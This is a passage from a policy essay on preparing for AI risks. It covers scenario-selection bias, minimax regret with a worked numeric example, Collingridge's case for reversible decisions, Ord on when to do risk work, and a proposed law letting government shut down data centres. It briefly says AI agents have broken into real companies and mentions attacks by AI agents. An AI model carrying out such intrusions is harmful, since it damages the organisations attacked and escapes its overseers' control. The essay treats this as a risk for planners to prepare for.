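Planning without probabilities can still be biased, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. When American emergency planners drew up 15 national scenarios in the mid-2000s, 12 of them involved terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists would have counted as useful in 80 per cent of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by announcing their dimensions in advance and covering every combination. But they also preferred threats with a clear trigger or tangible harm, so they would be unlikely to include a slow loss of human influence.

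Adding one future can change the best choice. Suppose the government in the earlier example also considers such a slow loss, in which it loses 95 units under targeted defence, 40 under measures against racing and 95 under general capacity. The regrets in that future are 55, 0 and 55. The maximum regrets across all four futures become 55, 50 and 55, so measures against racing are now the best choice. This would be true even if the new future had only a one-in-a-million chance, because maximum regret does not depend on likelihood.

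That is a serious objection to using the rule by itself, because a planner who wants a particular answer can get it by inventing a suitable disaster. Excluding the most far-fetched futures helps, but that requires a judgement about probability.

Counting scenarios equally has a related problem. If eight scenarios in a set of 32 concern biological threats, those threats get a quarter of the weight, as if someone had assigned them a 25 per cent probability. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the make-up of their library "becomes the implicit weighting". They don't want to assign explicit weights because that would bring back the forecasts they were trying to avoid.

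A planner can make these hidden judgements visible by calculating the probability at which the decision changes. In the first version of the example, that was 63 per cent for the cyberattack. Advisers who put the chance at 20 and 50 per cent can both support general capacity without settling their disagreement. If a third adviser puts it at 80 per cent, the government knows it is worth spending money to find out whether the chance is above 63 per cent. The calculation depends on the losses in the table, so the planner should vary those as well.

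### When to prepare

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the social scientist David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, a society can easily change its course but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Better foresight might have helped, but Collingridge put more faith in decisions that people can reverse once they learn they were wrong.

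Ord dealt with the same problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). A danger that is decades away is hard to see clearly, so research on its details is often more useful later. Other kinds of work lose value if they start late. Early work can set the direction of a field, train people, or bring in others to do more of the work. Some tasks also have to be done in sequence, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for lost years. Ord recommended spending the following decade mostly on such groundwork and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards.

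That decade is over, and AI agents have since broken into real companies. Ord's reasoning now supports a large increase in direct work on risks whose form is known, such as attacks by AI agents. For risks nobody can describe yet, it still supports training people and building institutions rather than writing detailed plans.

Planners can safely postpone a measure if they expect enough warning to complete it before the crisis. Suppose ministers expect six months' clear warning of an AI crisis. A list of emergency contacts takes a month to compile, and a joint exercise with AI companies takes three months to arrange, so both could wait. A new law that lets the government shut down a data centre might take two years, so work on it has to begin before the warning comes. There is little reason to delay the contact list either, because it costs almost nothing.

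Plans can also include the conditions for changing them. Hilton praises Thames Estuary 2100, a flood plan for the area around London, because planners can adapt it as they learn how fast the sea is rising. An AI equivalent might require more spending on defence once AI agents carry out a certain share of cyberattacks with little human help. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't set such triggers. A government can use it to identify which capabilities it needs, but not to decide when to pay for them.

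A power to shut down data centres shows why Collingridge's advice about reversible decisions matters. It could stop a dangerous AI system, but a government could also use it against a company that criticised ministers. Concentration of power is one of the threats in the pilot. Parliament could limit the power to defined emergencies, let a court review each use, and make the law expire after a few years unless members vote to renew it.
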